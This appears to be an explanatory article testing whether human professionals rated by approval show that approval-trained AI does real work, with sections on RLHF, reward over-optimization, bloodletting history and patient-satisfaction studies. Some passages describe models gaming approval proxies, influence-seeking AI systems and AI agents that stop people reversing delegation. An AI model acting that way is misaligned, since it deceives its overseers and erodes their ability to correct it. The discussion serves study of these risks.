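# Human professionals judged by approval as evidence that approval-seeking agents do real work

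## The argument from human professionals

The argument from human professionals is an analogy between people and AI systems. Developers train chatbots and other AI systems partly on human approval. People compare a system's answers, and training pushes the system towards the answers they prefer. A common worry is that the system will learn to please its judges instead of doing the job well. The argument is that doctors, lawyers and employees also depend on the approval of patients, clients and managers, and most of them seem to do competent work, so perhaps AI systems trained on approval will too.

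Written out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Patients, clients and managers reward professionals for winning their approval, with pay, custom and promotion.
2. Most professionals do real work, meaning work that is good by some measure independent of that approval.
3. An AI system trained on human approval resembles a professional in the respects that matter.
4. So an AI system trained on human approval will do real work.

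Even people who distrust this argument can find it somewhat persuasive. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who expects alignment to be hard, grants in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien* (2025) that it is reassuring, at first glance, that humans and language models do not behave like psychopaths all the time. He then tries to explain the observation away.

The argument has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that approval does not by itself ruin work. One profession whose members seek approval and still do measurably good work would be enough to show this. The strong reading is that approval is enough to secure good work, so a developer who trains a system on approval can expect it to become competent. The conclusion about AI needs the strong reading, or the weak one plus a reason to think that AI systems share whatever else keeps professionals competent.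 Most of the everyday evidence supports only the weak reading.

### Principals, proxies and credence goods

Economists call the person who delegates a task the principal and the one who carries it out the agent. A family that wants a new kitchen is a principal, and the builder it hires is its agent. Problems arise when the two want different things and the principal cannot see everything the agent does or knows. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, give the example of a gold mine whose owner cannot observe how hard the miner works. Hard work raises the chance of a $2,000 find from one in three to two in three; otherwise the mine yields $500. On a fixed wage the miner slacks, and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. With a $100 bonus for a good find the miner works hard, and the expected profit rises to about $1,433.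 The bonus works because it depends on the gold, which anyone can weigh. If it depended on how tired the miner looked, the miner would soon learn to look tired without working hard.

Looking tired would be a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the principal wants. Approval is also a proxy. A restaurant's star rating, for example, is a fairly good proxy for the quality of its food because the people who give the stars have eaten there.

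Clients sometimes cannot judge the quality of a service even after receiving it. Economists call such services credence goods, an idea that *Addictive Treatment* traces to Darby and Karni in 1973, and distinguish them from experience goods, whose quality the buyer learns by consuming them. A driver whose mechanic replaces the gearbox gets back a car that runs, but still does not know whether a cheap new seal would have fixed it. Liu, Rasch and colleagues (2025) write in *The role of diagnostic ability in markets for expert services* that experts in these markets know more than their customers about the right quality of treatment. Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues, in *Diagnostic Uncertainty and Insurance Coverage in Credence Goods Markets*, describe fraud by such experts as a common problem in health care and repairs. The argument draws its examples from these same trades, so its claim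 that most professionals do real work needs checking there.

The same gap can exist between an AI system and the people who judge it. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, start from the possibility that an advanced system knows far more about its surroundings than its developers or users do. It is then hardest to train the system to report honestly on things people cannot observe for themselves.

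### How a model learns from ratings

Developers usually train language models on approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2025) describes three steps, which became standard with OpenAI's InstructGPT model in 2022.

Developers begin with a model that has learned to predict the next word in a large body of text. They train it further on roughly ten thousand examples of instructions paired with good responses, so that it answers a question instead of continuing the text.

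Next they collect judgements. An annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. In an example from Lambert's *Lecture 1*, one answer explains the blue of the sky by the scattering of short wavelengths, while the other mentions light, the atmosphere "and stuff". From many such pairs the developers train a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r. The scores must fit the choices by the rule

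P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have an even chance of winning. A lead of two points gives the higher-scoring answer a chance of about 88%.

In the last step, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises the average score minus a penalty, which is β times a measure of how far the model has drifted from its starting point. A larger β keeps the model closer to that point. No person needs to read the new answers. The training target is a prediction of approval, and Lambert notes that even the original choices now often come from other AI systems.

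Lambert writes in his chapter on over-optimization that a reward model's score is at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs. With too much training, the score keeps rising while the chatbot's performance first improves and then declines. But he also reports that training on preferences alone improves mathematical reasoning and coding. This is evidence from AI itself for the weak reading: a model trained to seek high ratings can also get better at things that raters did not invent.

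Training on verifiable rewards replaces the judge with a program that checks whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct or whether code passes its tests. Developers sample several answers to each problem, adjust the model slightly towards the correct ones and repeat, sometimes over hundreds or thousands of passes through the same problems. Many developers have dropped the drift penalty for this kind of training, partly because, as Lambert explains, such rewards are less prone to over-optimization. A model can't pass the check through flattery, but the check is still a proxy, since code can pass every test and be hard to maintain.

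Current systems combine the two methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on reasoning problems with verifiable rewards, then trained it further with a mixture of those rewards and reward models for general preferences. Lambert now treats RLHF as one part of a longer process, used largely for style and preferences that are hard to quantify, and he sees developers shifting computing power towards verifiable rewards. This complicates the comparison with professionals. A model that writes correct code may have learned to do so from the tests, so its competence does not show that approval produced it.

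### The dispute over smarter agents

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, had already proposed that AI researchers learn from the economics of contracts, where conflict between principal and agent is a core subject. The argument over what that economics implies intensified in 2019 with an essay by Paul Christiano. Christiano worked on RLHF, which trains models on human judgement, between 2017 and 2020. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* he still defends that work, though he does not equate progress in RLHF with progress in alignment.

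In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) contrasts goals that are easy to measure with the goals behind them. Persuading someone, for example, is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true, and reducing reported crime is easier to measure than preventing crime. Trial and error works well on the measurable goals. Because machine learning can try enormous numbers of strategies, he expects it to widen the gap between how well we pursue the two kinds of goal. In his scenario, people at first notice the failures and repair the proxies, but the system later grows too complex for them to follow, and the proxies stop tracking the real goals. Police forces, for instance, end up creating a false sense of security, hiding their failures and suppressing complaints. Christiano also warns that training may produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such systems would score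 well, because performing well is a good way to gain influence.

The economist Robin Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that this did not fit what economists know about agents. He measures agency problems by the agency rent, the extra an agent can earn because the principal and rival agents cannot see everything it does and knows. Hanson finds it plausible that rents and losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. On his reading, Christiano's argument requires losses to grow so much faster than gains that people end up worse off than before. Economists have found that agency is harder with hidden information, noisy outcomes, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can coordinate, among other things, but not that smarter agents are worse, all else equal. Their models usually assume perfectly rational agents, and the resulting losses are modest.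 Hanson concludes that the burden of argument lies with whoever thinks AI is radically different.

If Hanson is right, an agent's skill is no reason for alarm, and the analogy with professionals has some theoretical support. But his claim assumes "all else equal", and a more capable agent will often know more things that its principal doesn't. Hanson himself lists hidden information as an aggravating factor.

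Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, objected that economic models of agency generally assume somebody enforces the contract. Hanson's examples come from settings where strong institutions punish gross betrayal, but in political history many advisers deposed the ruler they served. Armstrong doubted that existing institutions could restrain advanced AI in the way they restrain people.

Alexis Carlier and Davidson (2020) reviewed the dispute in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* and asked Christiano the central question of whether his scenario required enormous agency rents. He said it did not. Ordinary rents would make AI systems collectively richer, and humans, until then the only powerful party, would face a competitor. Barring conflict, people would still be better off in absolute terms, much as Americans gain from a richer China, but they would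 lose their share of influence over the future. If so, Hanson had refuted a claim that Christiano does not hold, and the worst losses come after the delegated job is done, a period that agency models do not cover.

The review undercuts Hanson more directly on the question of smarter agents. After a long search, and after consulting several contract theorists, Carlier and Davidson found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that theorists could build such models but had mostly not needed them for the questions they were asking. So the literature lacks a result about smarter agents because theorists have mostly not looked for one. Another economist, Daniel Garrett, made a similar point about ignorant principals. A principal who does not know that a harmful action is possible can easily end up paying for it, and theorists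 give such cases little attention because the conclusion is so obvious.

Carlier and Davidson give Armstrong's objection less weight. They accept that enforcement fails against an AI too powerful to punish, but expect it to work while AI systems are about as capable as people, or where other AI systems do the enforcing. They add that people would promptly stop using agents they could not hold to a bargain. A cautious reader might not rely on that last point, since people keep using unreliable agents as long as the gains look larger than the losses.

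 The point is the weakest in their reply.

Each side concedes some points. Hanson allows that something special about AI might still prove Christiano right, and that AI systems which out-earn people could come to own most capital. Christiano does not know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, and he expects people to get richer for a while, with the early stages looking much like corporate lobbying. Carlier and Davidson concede that Hanson's reading of the original essay was reasonable and that competition between easily copied AI systems might keep rents low. They conclude that existing models provide little evidence for or against either scenario, because the results depend so heavily on the assumptions. Theory does not settle the question, which is a reason to look at professionals whose work has been measured.

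### Why competence is hard to credit to approval

No professional works for approval alone. A doctor whom patients like has also passed examinations, answers to a licensing board, can be sued for malpractice, works beside colleagues who recognise bad medicine, and may want the patients to get well. The doctor's good work reflects all of these influences together, so it cannot show what approval would achieve by itself.

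*The Greedy Doctor Problem* (2021), a thought experiment by Jan Kirchner, imagines a rich patient with no medical knowledge who hires a doctor who cares only about the fee. If the patient pays for each disease found, the doctor always reports disease, and if the patient pays for good news, the doctor always reports good news. A flat fee gives the doctor no reason to prefer a true diagnosis to a random one. Kirchner then simulated a cleverer scheme with two doctors, in which one is paid only when both say "healthy" and the other only when both say "treatment". Once he forced them to use the two diagnoses equally often, they learned to agree, but in half of the cases they agreed on the opposite of the truth.

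The simulation gives less incentive to do real work than RLHF does, because the fee never depends on the patient's health, while a human rater can often spot a wrong answer. *Credence goods, costly diagnosis and subjective evaluation* models a client who sees whether the treatment worked and pays according to that private judgement. Under certain conditions this secures the best possible outcome, so approval can be enough, but only with the right arrangements.

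One such arrangement is the power to dismiss. Christiano compared AI systems to employees on the podcast AXRP (2021), but he was no longer comfortable with the comparison when it came to dismissal. He argued that once people have delegated their work to a hundred billion such employees, they have no other options left, and the employees could stop them from reversing the decision.

To find out what approval contributes in a given profession, or in a trained model, one has to ask four things:

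1. What measures quality apart from approval? Without such a measure, a claim of competence rests on reputation, which is approval over again.
2. How closely does approval track that measure? A diner's verdict on a meal may track it well, and a driver's verdict on a gearbox hardly at all.
3. What else holds the work up? If training, law or conscience does most of the lifting, the case supports only the weak reading.
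4. How strongly does the agent pursue approval? A loose proxy may do little harm to someone who gives it an occasional thought, and a great deal under relentless optimization.

In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (2026) imagines Alex, who admires Hugh, a man who prizes honesty. Alex would love Hugh's praise and could win it by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But he dislikes the plan, because the Hugh he imagines is appalled by it now, whatever the real Hugh might say later. An agent that only maximised Hugh's future praise would trick him. Byrnes thinks something like Alex's pride might be possible in a machine, but says he does not know how to get from there to a safe one.

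## Bloodletting and satisfied patients

For centuries, European physicians treated fevers and inflammations by draining blood from a vein. *The history of bloodletting* (Greenstone, 2010) traces the practice to Egypt about 3,000 years ago and places its European peak in the nineteenth century. Bloodletting is a hard case for the argument from human professionals, because the doctors who practiced it had long training, watchful colleagues, reputations to protect and grateful patients.

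An 1889 article, *Bleeding Revived*, argued that bloodletting could not have become so popular without merit, much as people now defend professionals in general. "Nothing but proved success could ever have established the operation" in such repute, the writer claimed. Bleeding had almost gone out of fashion by then. Other doctors had already compared death rates, and their figures are evidence against his claim.

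### Willing patients and sincere doctors

Patients asked to be bled. According to *Bleeding in Italy*, an 1861 medical notice, people in many parts of Pennsylvania had a generation earlier "insisted upon being bled at least twice a year", in spring and autumn, to stay well. The historian Annelie Drakman, who read 8,807 annual reports by Swedish provincial doctors from 1820 to 1900, describes one from 1845 in *The Open Body Closed* (2024). Its author wrote that the local peasants relied on bleeding whenever they felt stiff or heavy. When George Washington lay dying in 1799, his wife begged the man bleeding him not to take much. Washington raised his hand to keep the blood flowing and, according to the eyewitness record in Mount Vernon's *The Diary Account*, said "more, more".

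Doctors profited from bleeding patients who wanted it and risked losing people's trust if they refused. The 1849 note *Phlebotomy in Ancient Times* mentions a fashionable surgeon who earned over a thousand guineas a year from bleeding alone. In *Life and Writings of Botalli* (1861), a retired Philadelphia physician recalled that forty years earlier people had distrusted any colleague who opposed bloodletting as "timorous and unreliable".

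Many of these doctors plainly believed in what they did. Benjamin Rush, the best-known American practitioner of bloodletting, stayed in Philadelphia during the yellow fever epidemic of 1793 when others fled, and lost his sister and three apprentices to the disease. When he fell ill, he took his own treatment. But Thomas (1969), in *James Lind and Benjamin Rush*, remarks that testing the treatment does not seem to have occurred to Rush.

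### Counting the dead

Van Helmont had proposed a test a century and a half earlier. In *Ortus medicinæ*, published in 1648 after his death, he challenged orthodox physicians to divide 200 or 500 poor people with fevers into two groups by casting lots. He would treat one group without bleeding, they would treat the other as they liked, and both sides would count the funerals. Each side would stake 300 florins. The trial almost certainly never took place. The James Lind Library's *A challenge to Galenic medical theory and practice* points out that van Helmont would have boasted of a win and could not have gone on publishing his attacks after a loss. The challenge may have been mere rhetoric, but it included a comparison group and an outcome that did not depend on anyone's opinion, both of which bloodletting lacked.

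In 1828, Pierre Louis, a physician in Paris, published a comparison of early and late bloodletting in 77 patients with clearly defined pneumonia who had all been healthy beforehand. Doctors had bled all of them, so Louis could not compare bleeding with not bleeding. Of the 41 patients bled in the first four days, 18 (44%) died, compared with 9 (25%) of the 36 bled between the fifth day and the ninth. But the illness was about three days shorter in the early group.

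Louis found the death rates "startling and apparently absurd" and looked for other explanations. The average ages were close, 41 and 38, but the early group had nearly twice as many patients over fifty. He also suspected that the late group had already passed the worst of the illness, though he found no difference in the severity of the two groups' symptoms. That suspicion is hard to dismiss, because a patient who died on the third day could not have been in the late group. Louis concluded that bleeding had a narrow use, but that doctors should not neglect it in severe inflammation of an important organ.

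The epidemiologist Alfredo Morabia has reanalysed the figures. In the James Lind Library's *The bloodletting controversy*, he reports that the patients bled early did worse whichever method one uses, with a p-value of 0.07. If the timing of the bleeding made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The result falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, but Morabia thinks it makes a protective effect highly unlikely. His earlier article, *P. C. A. Louis and the birth of clinical epidemiology* (1996), adds that early bleeding seems to have shortened the illness only in patients who survived it, so the survivors may have had some reason to be satisfied with the treatment.

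Louis had no patients who went without bleeding. Józef Dietl, a physician in Vienna, did. An American editorial, *Treatment of Pneumonitis, Etc* (1852), gives the results of his first comparison:

| Treatment for pneumonia | Patients | Deaths | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bleeding | 85 | 17 | 20% |
| Tartar emetic, a drug that causes vomiting | 106 | 22 | 21% |
| No active treatment | 189 | 14 | 7% |

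Nobody had assigned the patients to treatments by lot, and the editorial repeats a colleague's complaint that the figures left out the patients' ages, nourishment and type of disease. Dietl then reported on 750 patients whom the great hospital of Vienna treated between 1847 and 1850 with little more than gum-water and soothing drinks. *Of Bloodletting in Pneumonia* (1853) records that 69 of them died, about 9%, and that all who died had some complication besides pneumonia. This larger series shows how well patients could do without bleeding, but it had no bled group for comparison, so it doesn't show how the same patients would have done with bleeding. It also left out people whose pneumonia had followed another serious illness such as typhus.

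Differences between patients could easily mislead. *The Experience of Various Kinds of Treatment in Pneumonia* (1855) reports that the physician C. H. F. Routh collected some 7,000 cases and found death rates from 3% to 31%, depending heavily on age, sex and complications.

*The possible effects of iron loss from bloodletting on mortality from pneumonia* (Brabin, 2021) pooled nineteenth-century hospital reports. Of 2,648 patients who were bled, 19.9% died, compared with 12.8% of the 3,486 who were not. The results varied widely between hospitals. In one Stockholm hospital, the death rate fell only from 11.5% to 10.2% when doctors stopped bleeding patients. At the Edinburgh Royal Infirmary it fell from 34.3% to 2.6%, too large a drop for one change of treatment to explain. Most of the patients who were not bled were also treated in later years, when other care may have improved. No one has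 run a randomised trial of bleeding for pneumonia. Bleeding probably did harm, especially in large amounts, but the size of the harm is uncertain.

### Why satisfied patients gave no warning

Dietl's figures explain much of the patients' gratitude. Of the 189 people who had no active treatment, 175 recovered, so more than nine in ten patients could get well under a doctor who did nothing useful. Homeopathic patients in the same comparison died at the same rate as the untreated ones, and the survivors were presumably grateful to their homeopaths.

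Bleeding also made people feel better. Louis described a young man who came into the Pitié hospital in Paris within a day of falling ill, in pain and fighting for breath. Doctors took 25 ounces of blood, until he fainted. He soon felt great relief, and the next day many onlookers thought the pneumonia had gone, but Louis listened to his chest and found that the disease had spread. It kept spreading until the fifth day. An 1836 review of Louis's work, printed under the title *An Essay on Clinical Instruction*, argued that bleeding had kept its reputation through the ages because of this sort of immediate relief. Dietl himself admitted that bleeding eased the breathing for a while, and that patients who went without it found their breathlessness almost intolerable. Patients had good reason to say that bleeding made them feel better, but they couldn't judge well whether it had improved their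 chances of living.

Patients also could not easily find fault with the theory, because they shared it. According to Drakman, Swedish doctors and peasants both thought of illness as a blocked or sluggish flow that bleeding would restart. Even failure did not count against the treatment. The 1836 reviewer recalled that when a first bleeding did not stop an inflammation, British doctors had assumed they had taken too little blood and bled the patient again.

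The retired Philadelphia physician told a story of this kind, apparently without noticing that it counted against him. Around 1820 he bled a woman day after day for an inflamed eye, but the only effect was that she fainted badly. In despair, he went to his old professor, who told him to continue. After two more bleedings the inflammation cleared, and he counted the case as a success. He never considered that the eye might have healed without the bleeding, and perhaps sooner.

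An invented example shows how little a doctor could learn from such cases. Suppose that 100 people have pneumonia, that 80 would recover untreated, and that only 75 recover when a doctor bleeds them. If we also assume, for simplicity, that bleeding saves nobody, the doctor has killed five people. He sees 25 deaths from a disease that everyone knows to be deadly, and he cannot tell those five from the 20 who would have died anyway. He also sees 75 people who were very ill, lost some blood, felt some relief and got well. All 75 would have recovered without him, but none of them can know that, and all of them may recommend him to their friends. The five people he killed cannot complain. To see the harm, the doctor would need to know that 80 would have recovered untreated, and he cannot find that out while he bleeds everybody.

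Keeping careful records of his own practice would hardly help him. If he treats 20 such patients a year, bleeding kills one more of them a year than would otherwise die, a difference he could easily put down to chance. Even van Helmont's trial might have misled, because with 100 patients on each side and these recovery rates, the bleeders would have matched or beaten the other side about one time in five. A modern trial would need roughly 1,100 patients in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

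### How bleeding went out of use

Comparison groups let doctors see what their patients' gratitude had hidden, but few doctors were eager to use them. *Researches on the Effects of Bloodletting in Some Inflammatory Diseases* (1837), a review of Louis's book and some similar counts from Boston, complained that British doctors mostly asked, "To what purpose this counting?" Louis himself was unhappy that some readers thought he had rejected bloodletting.

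In the 1850s two Edinburgh professors argued over why fewer pneumonia patients were dying as bleeding declined. John Hughes Bennett thought it was because doctors had given up a dangerous treatment. William Alison thought the disease had changed from a strong type that called for bleeding to a weak type that did not. Almost everyone who joined the debate took Alison's side.

Bleeding still declined, mostly without open debate. Drakman searched the indexes of the two main Swedish medical journals for the whole century and found no discussion of whether it worked. Provincial doctors stopped describing it as their own practice and began describing it as something ignorant peasants did. One doctor, who had prescribed bleeding himself two years earlier, wrote in 1860 that he had been sternly lecturing people who practised "this despicable art". Drakman suggests that doctors had come to picture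 the body as closed, so that lost blood meant lost strength. If she is right, the death counts had less to do with the decline than one might hope.

Physicians did not give up bloodletting entirely, either. William Osler, one of the most admired physicians of his generation, wrote in his 1892 textbook that for fifty years the profession had "certainly bled too little", and that a timely bleeding might save life in pneumonia (quoted in Hektoen International, 2021). Brabin found the recommendation in editions up to 1947, by then to relieve pressure in the veins when heart failure complicated pneumonia.

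### Sincere error and gaming

A defender of the argument from professionals can reply that these doctors were mistaken, which is a different problem from gaming. An agent games approval when it does whatever wins approval, whether or not the work is any good, like the gold miner who learns to look tired. A sincerely mistaken doctor is trying to do good work but has a false belief about how to do it. Rush, for example, believed in his treatment and took it himself.

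The reply is partly right, because bloodletting is poor evidence that approval corrupts people. Swedish provincial doctors were meant to draw about half their income from the state, and they bled their patients too. Doctors with no need to please anyone would probably have done the same, since nobody knew much better.

But the argument from professionals claims that most of them do real work, which takes more than good intentions. Conscience made these doctors sincere, but they were still wrong about bloodletting. Concern for reputation may have made matters worse, since patients lost trust in doctors who refused to bleed them. When patients prefer doctors who bleed them, doctors who honestly believe in bloodletting will prosper, and a false belief can spread through the profession without any deceit. A language model could pick up its raters' mistakes in the same way.

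Doctors could also be insincere and get good results. Griswold reports in *Some Observations on the Use of the Lancet* that by 1881 public opinion in his part of Connecticut had turned against bleeding, largely because of travelling lecturers and peddled books that he considered ignorant. He still believed in the treatment for some patients and thought most doctors of the old school did too, but they gave it up anyway. He warned that a single death after a bleeding would harm a young doctor's career more than a dozen deaths without one. These doctors put their patients' approval ahead of their own judgement, which probably made their patients safer.

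## Patient ratings and the quality of modern medical care

Bloodletting lasted so long partly because few people compared patients' gratitude with their outcomes. Modern researchers can make that comparison because hospitals and insurers survey patients with standard questionnaires, and the answers can be linked to bills, hospital records and death certificates. In 2018, patients' reports of their experience made up a quarter of the score that Medicare, the US government's insurance for older people, used to adjust its payments to hospitals, according to *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* (Trinh, Fortier and Kain, 2019).

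### Satisfied patients and death rates

*The Cost of Satisfaction* (Fenton, Jerant and colleagues, 2012) is the best-known warning about patient approval. The researchers used a national survey that followed 51,946 American adults for two years each. Patients reported how often their doctors listened carefully, explained things clearly, showed respect and spent enough time with them, and rated their health care from 0 to 10. The researchers combined these five answers into one score and compared the most satisfied quarter of patients with the least satisfied.

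In the following year, the most satisfied patients cost 8.8% more to treat and spent 9.1% more on prescription drugs. Their odds of a hospital stay were 12% higher. The researchers also had death records for 36,428 of the patients, covering just under four years on average, and the most satisfied of these had a 26% higher risk of dying. These figures allow for differences in age, income, insurance, chronic illness and earlier use of care.

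Fenton and colleagues suggest that doctors may please patients by providing discretionary care, meaning tests and treatments that bring little or no benefit but can do harm. They cite research in which doctors whose pay depended more on patient satisfaction were more likely to order advanced scans for acute back pain.

The researchers checked whether very sick patients explained the result, since such patients may depend on their doctors, grow fond of them and die sooner whatever the doctors do. When they left out patients who had three or more chronic diseases and described their health as poor, the extra risk of death among the most satisfied rose to 44%. The most satisfied patients also felt healthier, with 28% calling their health excellent, compared with 16% of the least satisfied. Hung, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Patient-Reported Outcomes and Total Health Care Expenditure in Prediction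 of Patient Satisfaction*, found the same pattern among 10,157 adults. Compared with people in fair or poor health, those in excellent health had about six times the odds of being satisfied a year later. High spenders were also more satisfied, which fits the 2012 finding on cost.

Other objections are harder to answer. In *Satisfied to Death*, Friedberg, Safran and Schneider (2012) gave several methodological reasons why the link might be spurious. According to slides from UCLA, more than half of the deaths came over two years after the survey, more than half of the patients with the best experiences reported worse ones a year later, and health care could have prevented only 21% of deaths. Suppose 100 of the least satisfied patients die, 21 of them from preventable causes. A 26% higher death rate means 26 extra deaths in an equally large satisfied group. If all 26 were preventable, preventable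 deaths would have to rise from 21 to 47. That is hard to believe, although needless treatment can also kill in ways that this count might not include, such as a bad reaction to a drug.

Most of the original team then repeated the study on 92,952 people and counted only deaths within two years. Jerant, Fiscella and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Satisfaction with Clinicians and Short-Term Mortality in a US National Sample*, found no link between satisfaction and death after adjusting for age, sex, income and similar characteristics. A link appeared only when they also adjusted for patients' self-rated health. The most satisfied quarter then had 57% higher odds of dying. This pattern held for women but not for men, which would be odd if doctors were causing deaths by pleasing their patients.

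Temperament might explain some of this. Suppose that Ann and Beth both call their health good, but Ann is cheerful and has a failing heart, while Beth is gloomy and has a sore knee. Ann will probably rate her doctor higher and die sooner, though her doctor may have caused neither. Further adjustment for chronic diseases and use of care did not weaken the link between satisfaction and death, so any such differences would have to be in the severity of illness, which a count of diseases does not measure. Jerant and colleagues suggest that something about the more satisfied women may explain the link. The studies are fair evidence that satisfied patients receive more care, but poor evidence that satisfaction raises their risk of death.

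### Better-rated hospitals

Hospitals that patients rate highly tend to have better results, but this does not show that the hospitals caused those results, because healthier patients may choose them. Doyle, Graves and Gruber avoided this problem in *Evaluating Measures of Hospital Quality* by studying ambulances.

In many American towns several ambulance companies serve the same streets, and chance largely decides which one answers a call. The companies tend to take patients to different hospitals. In New York, fire department ambulances took 64% of patients who lived near a public hospital to that hospital, while private non-profit ambulances took 29%. Two neighbours with the same emergency can therefore end up in different hospitals. The economists compared patients like these, using 546,700 Medicare admissions for emergencies such as strokes and broken hips, where people have little choice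 about going to hospital.

Before making the ambulance comparison, they found that a patient-experience score ten points higher (the average was 67) was associated with a 30-day readmission rate 1.1 percentage points lower (the average was 15%) and a death rate about half a point lower (the average was 17%). In the ambulance comparison, patients taken by chance to hospitals with lower satisfaction scores were also more likely to return to hospital and more likely to die. Across all the quality measures they tested, high-scoring hospitals improved outcomes by 10% to 15% over low-scoring ones.

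This is strong evidence that patients notice something real. It is consistent with the weak results for individual patients, because a hospital's score averages over many cheerful and gloomy people. Patients can also see a good deal of what happens on a ward, such as whether a nurse comes when they ring and whether anyone explains the medicines before they go home. A hospital that gets these things right may also be careful about things patients cannot see. But the study tests whether approval identifies good hospitals, not whether they became good by seeking it.

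Some of the newer evidence is partly circular. Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the association between patient satisfaction and hospital quality*, compared patients' ratings with the safety grades that the non-profit Leapfrog gave to 1,390 American hospitals. On a five-point scale, the average rating fell from 3.3 at hospitals with an A to 1.6 at the seven hospitals with an F. But Leapfrog's safety grade includes five measures of patient experience, so it already partly reflects patients' opinions.

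Other results are mixed. Goodrich and Lazenby (2022) reviewed 30 studies in *Elements of patient satisfaction*. They list low hospital mortality among the factors associated with satisfaction, but found no such relation for complications, safety indicators or readmissions. Trinh and colleagues cite a study of 373 medical practices that found no significant relation between patients' experience and clinical outcomes. But *Patient-reported experiences and outcomes following hospital care* reports that chronically ill adults who gave the worst ratings of whether hospital care had helped them had twice the risk of readmission, so their ratings were probably accurate.

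### Antibiotics and five-star ratings

The treatment of colds and bronchitis is a good test of whether doctors trade quality for approval. Many patients want antibiotics for these infections, even though viruses cause most of them and antibiotics do not work against viruses.

Kambam, Salehian and colleagues (2024), in *Association Between Antibiotic Receipt and Provider Rating Within a National Telemedicine Practice*, studied 47,695 video visits that patients had rated from one to five stars. They left out patients with another condition that might call for antibiotics. After adjustment for diagnosis, visit length and other factors, the odds of a five-star rating were about 2.6 times as high when the patient got an antibiotic as when the patient got no prescription, and about 1.6 times as high when the patient got another kind of prescription, such as a cough medicine or nasal spray.

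| Prescription | Rated visits | Five stars | One star |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antibiotic | 7,074 | 97.7% | 0.1% |
| Another medicine | 29,654 | 95.6% | 0.4% |
| None | 10,967 | 92.4% | 2.4% |

Kambam and colleagues doubt that the gap in five-star ratings matters much, since nearly everyone gave five stars. The gap in one-star ratings may matter more. A doctor with 120 ratings a year, about the typical number in the study, would get roughly three one-star ratings by prescribing nothing to anyone, and probably none by prescribing antibiotics to everyone. This assumes that the prescriptions caused the difference, which the study cannot establish, but a doctor who remembers angry patients might well believe they did. Prescribing cough medicines or sprays instead of antibiotics also avoided most of the bad ratings.

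The company had trained its doctors to explain why antibiotics would not help. The doctors prescribed antibiotics in about 15% of the rated visits, far less often than earlier studies of telemedicine had found, and still got five stars from 95% of patients. They could largely practise good medicine and win their patients' approval, though 30% of the bronchitis patients still received an antibiotic.

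*Are Patient Views about Antibiotics Related to Clinician Perceptions, Management and Outcome?* (Coenen, Francis and colleagues, 2013) followed 2,690 adults in 13 European countries who saw a doctor or nurse about a cough. About 41% hoped for antibiotics, 10% asked for them, and 54% got them. Patients who wanted antibiotics were no sicker than the rest and recovered no faster with them. Those who had hoped for antibiotics were less satisfied when they went home without them, but for the rest, a prescription made no clear difference to satisfaction.

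Clinicians' guesses about what patients wanted mattered more. When a clinician thought a patient wanted antibiotics, the odds of a prescription were about twelve times as high, even after adjustment for symptoms and for what the patient actually wanted. Yet clinicians recognised only about half of the patients who had hoped for antibiotics, and a third of those they thought wanted them had not hoped for them. They identified only 15 of the 123 unhappy patients. Because the same clinician recorded both the guess and the prescription, some may have decided to prescribe first and then assumed the patient wanted it. But if the guesses did lead to the prescriptions, many clinicians were giving unnecessary drugs to win approval they would have had anyway.

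### How much recommended care patients receive

Ratings can be used to compare hospitals, but they cannot show how good the better one is. Measuring that requires deciding what good care consists of and checking whether patients got it.

Elizabeth McGlynn and colleagues measured how often patients received recommended care in *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (2003). Panels of experts chose 439 indicators for 30 conditions and for preventive care. Each indicator was something a doctor should or should not do for a particular group of patients. The researchers then checked two years of medical records for about 6,700 adults in 12 metropolitan areas. Patients had received 54.9% of the recommended care.

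The figure counts each recommended step, so it does not mean that doctors were wrong nearly half the time. A doctor who diagnosed diabetes correctly and chose the right drug could still lose marks for a missed eye examination. Some doctors may also have given advice without writing it down. Scores ranged from 78.7% for cataracts to 10.5% for alcohol dependence. Doctors mostly failed by omission. They left out about 46% of the care that patients needed, but went wrong only about 11% of the time on the indicators for care that patients should not get.

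Patients can't easily tell when a doctor has left out part of their care. If a doctor forgets to order a blood test, the appointment is shorter and the patient doesn't know to complain. Patient approval therefore gives doctors little reason to correct omissions, which are their most common fault.

David Levine, Jeffrey Linder and Bruce Landon made a later comparison in *The Quality of Outpatient Care Delivered to Adults in the United States, 2002 to 2013*. Their numbers do not continue the 2003 series exactly, because they used different indicators and the same national survey as the satisfaction studies. The share of patients who received recommended medical treatments rose from 36% to 42%, and the share who received recommended counselling rose from 43% to 50%. But the share of cases in which doctors avoided inappropriate antibiotics fell from 50% to 44%. Over the same years, the share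 of patients who rated their care highly rose from 72% to 77%, which matched the improvements in treatment and counselling but not the worsening use of antibiotics.

### Counting low-value care

Researchers usually use insurance claims to count low-value care, meaning services that bring little or no benefit to the patients who receive them. A claim records the patient's age, a diagnosis, the service and the date. It seldom records why the doctor ordered the service, so researchers have to write rules to guess the reason.

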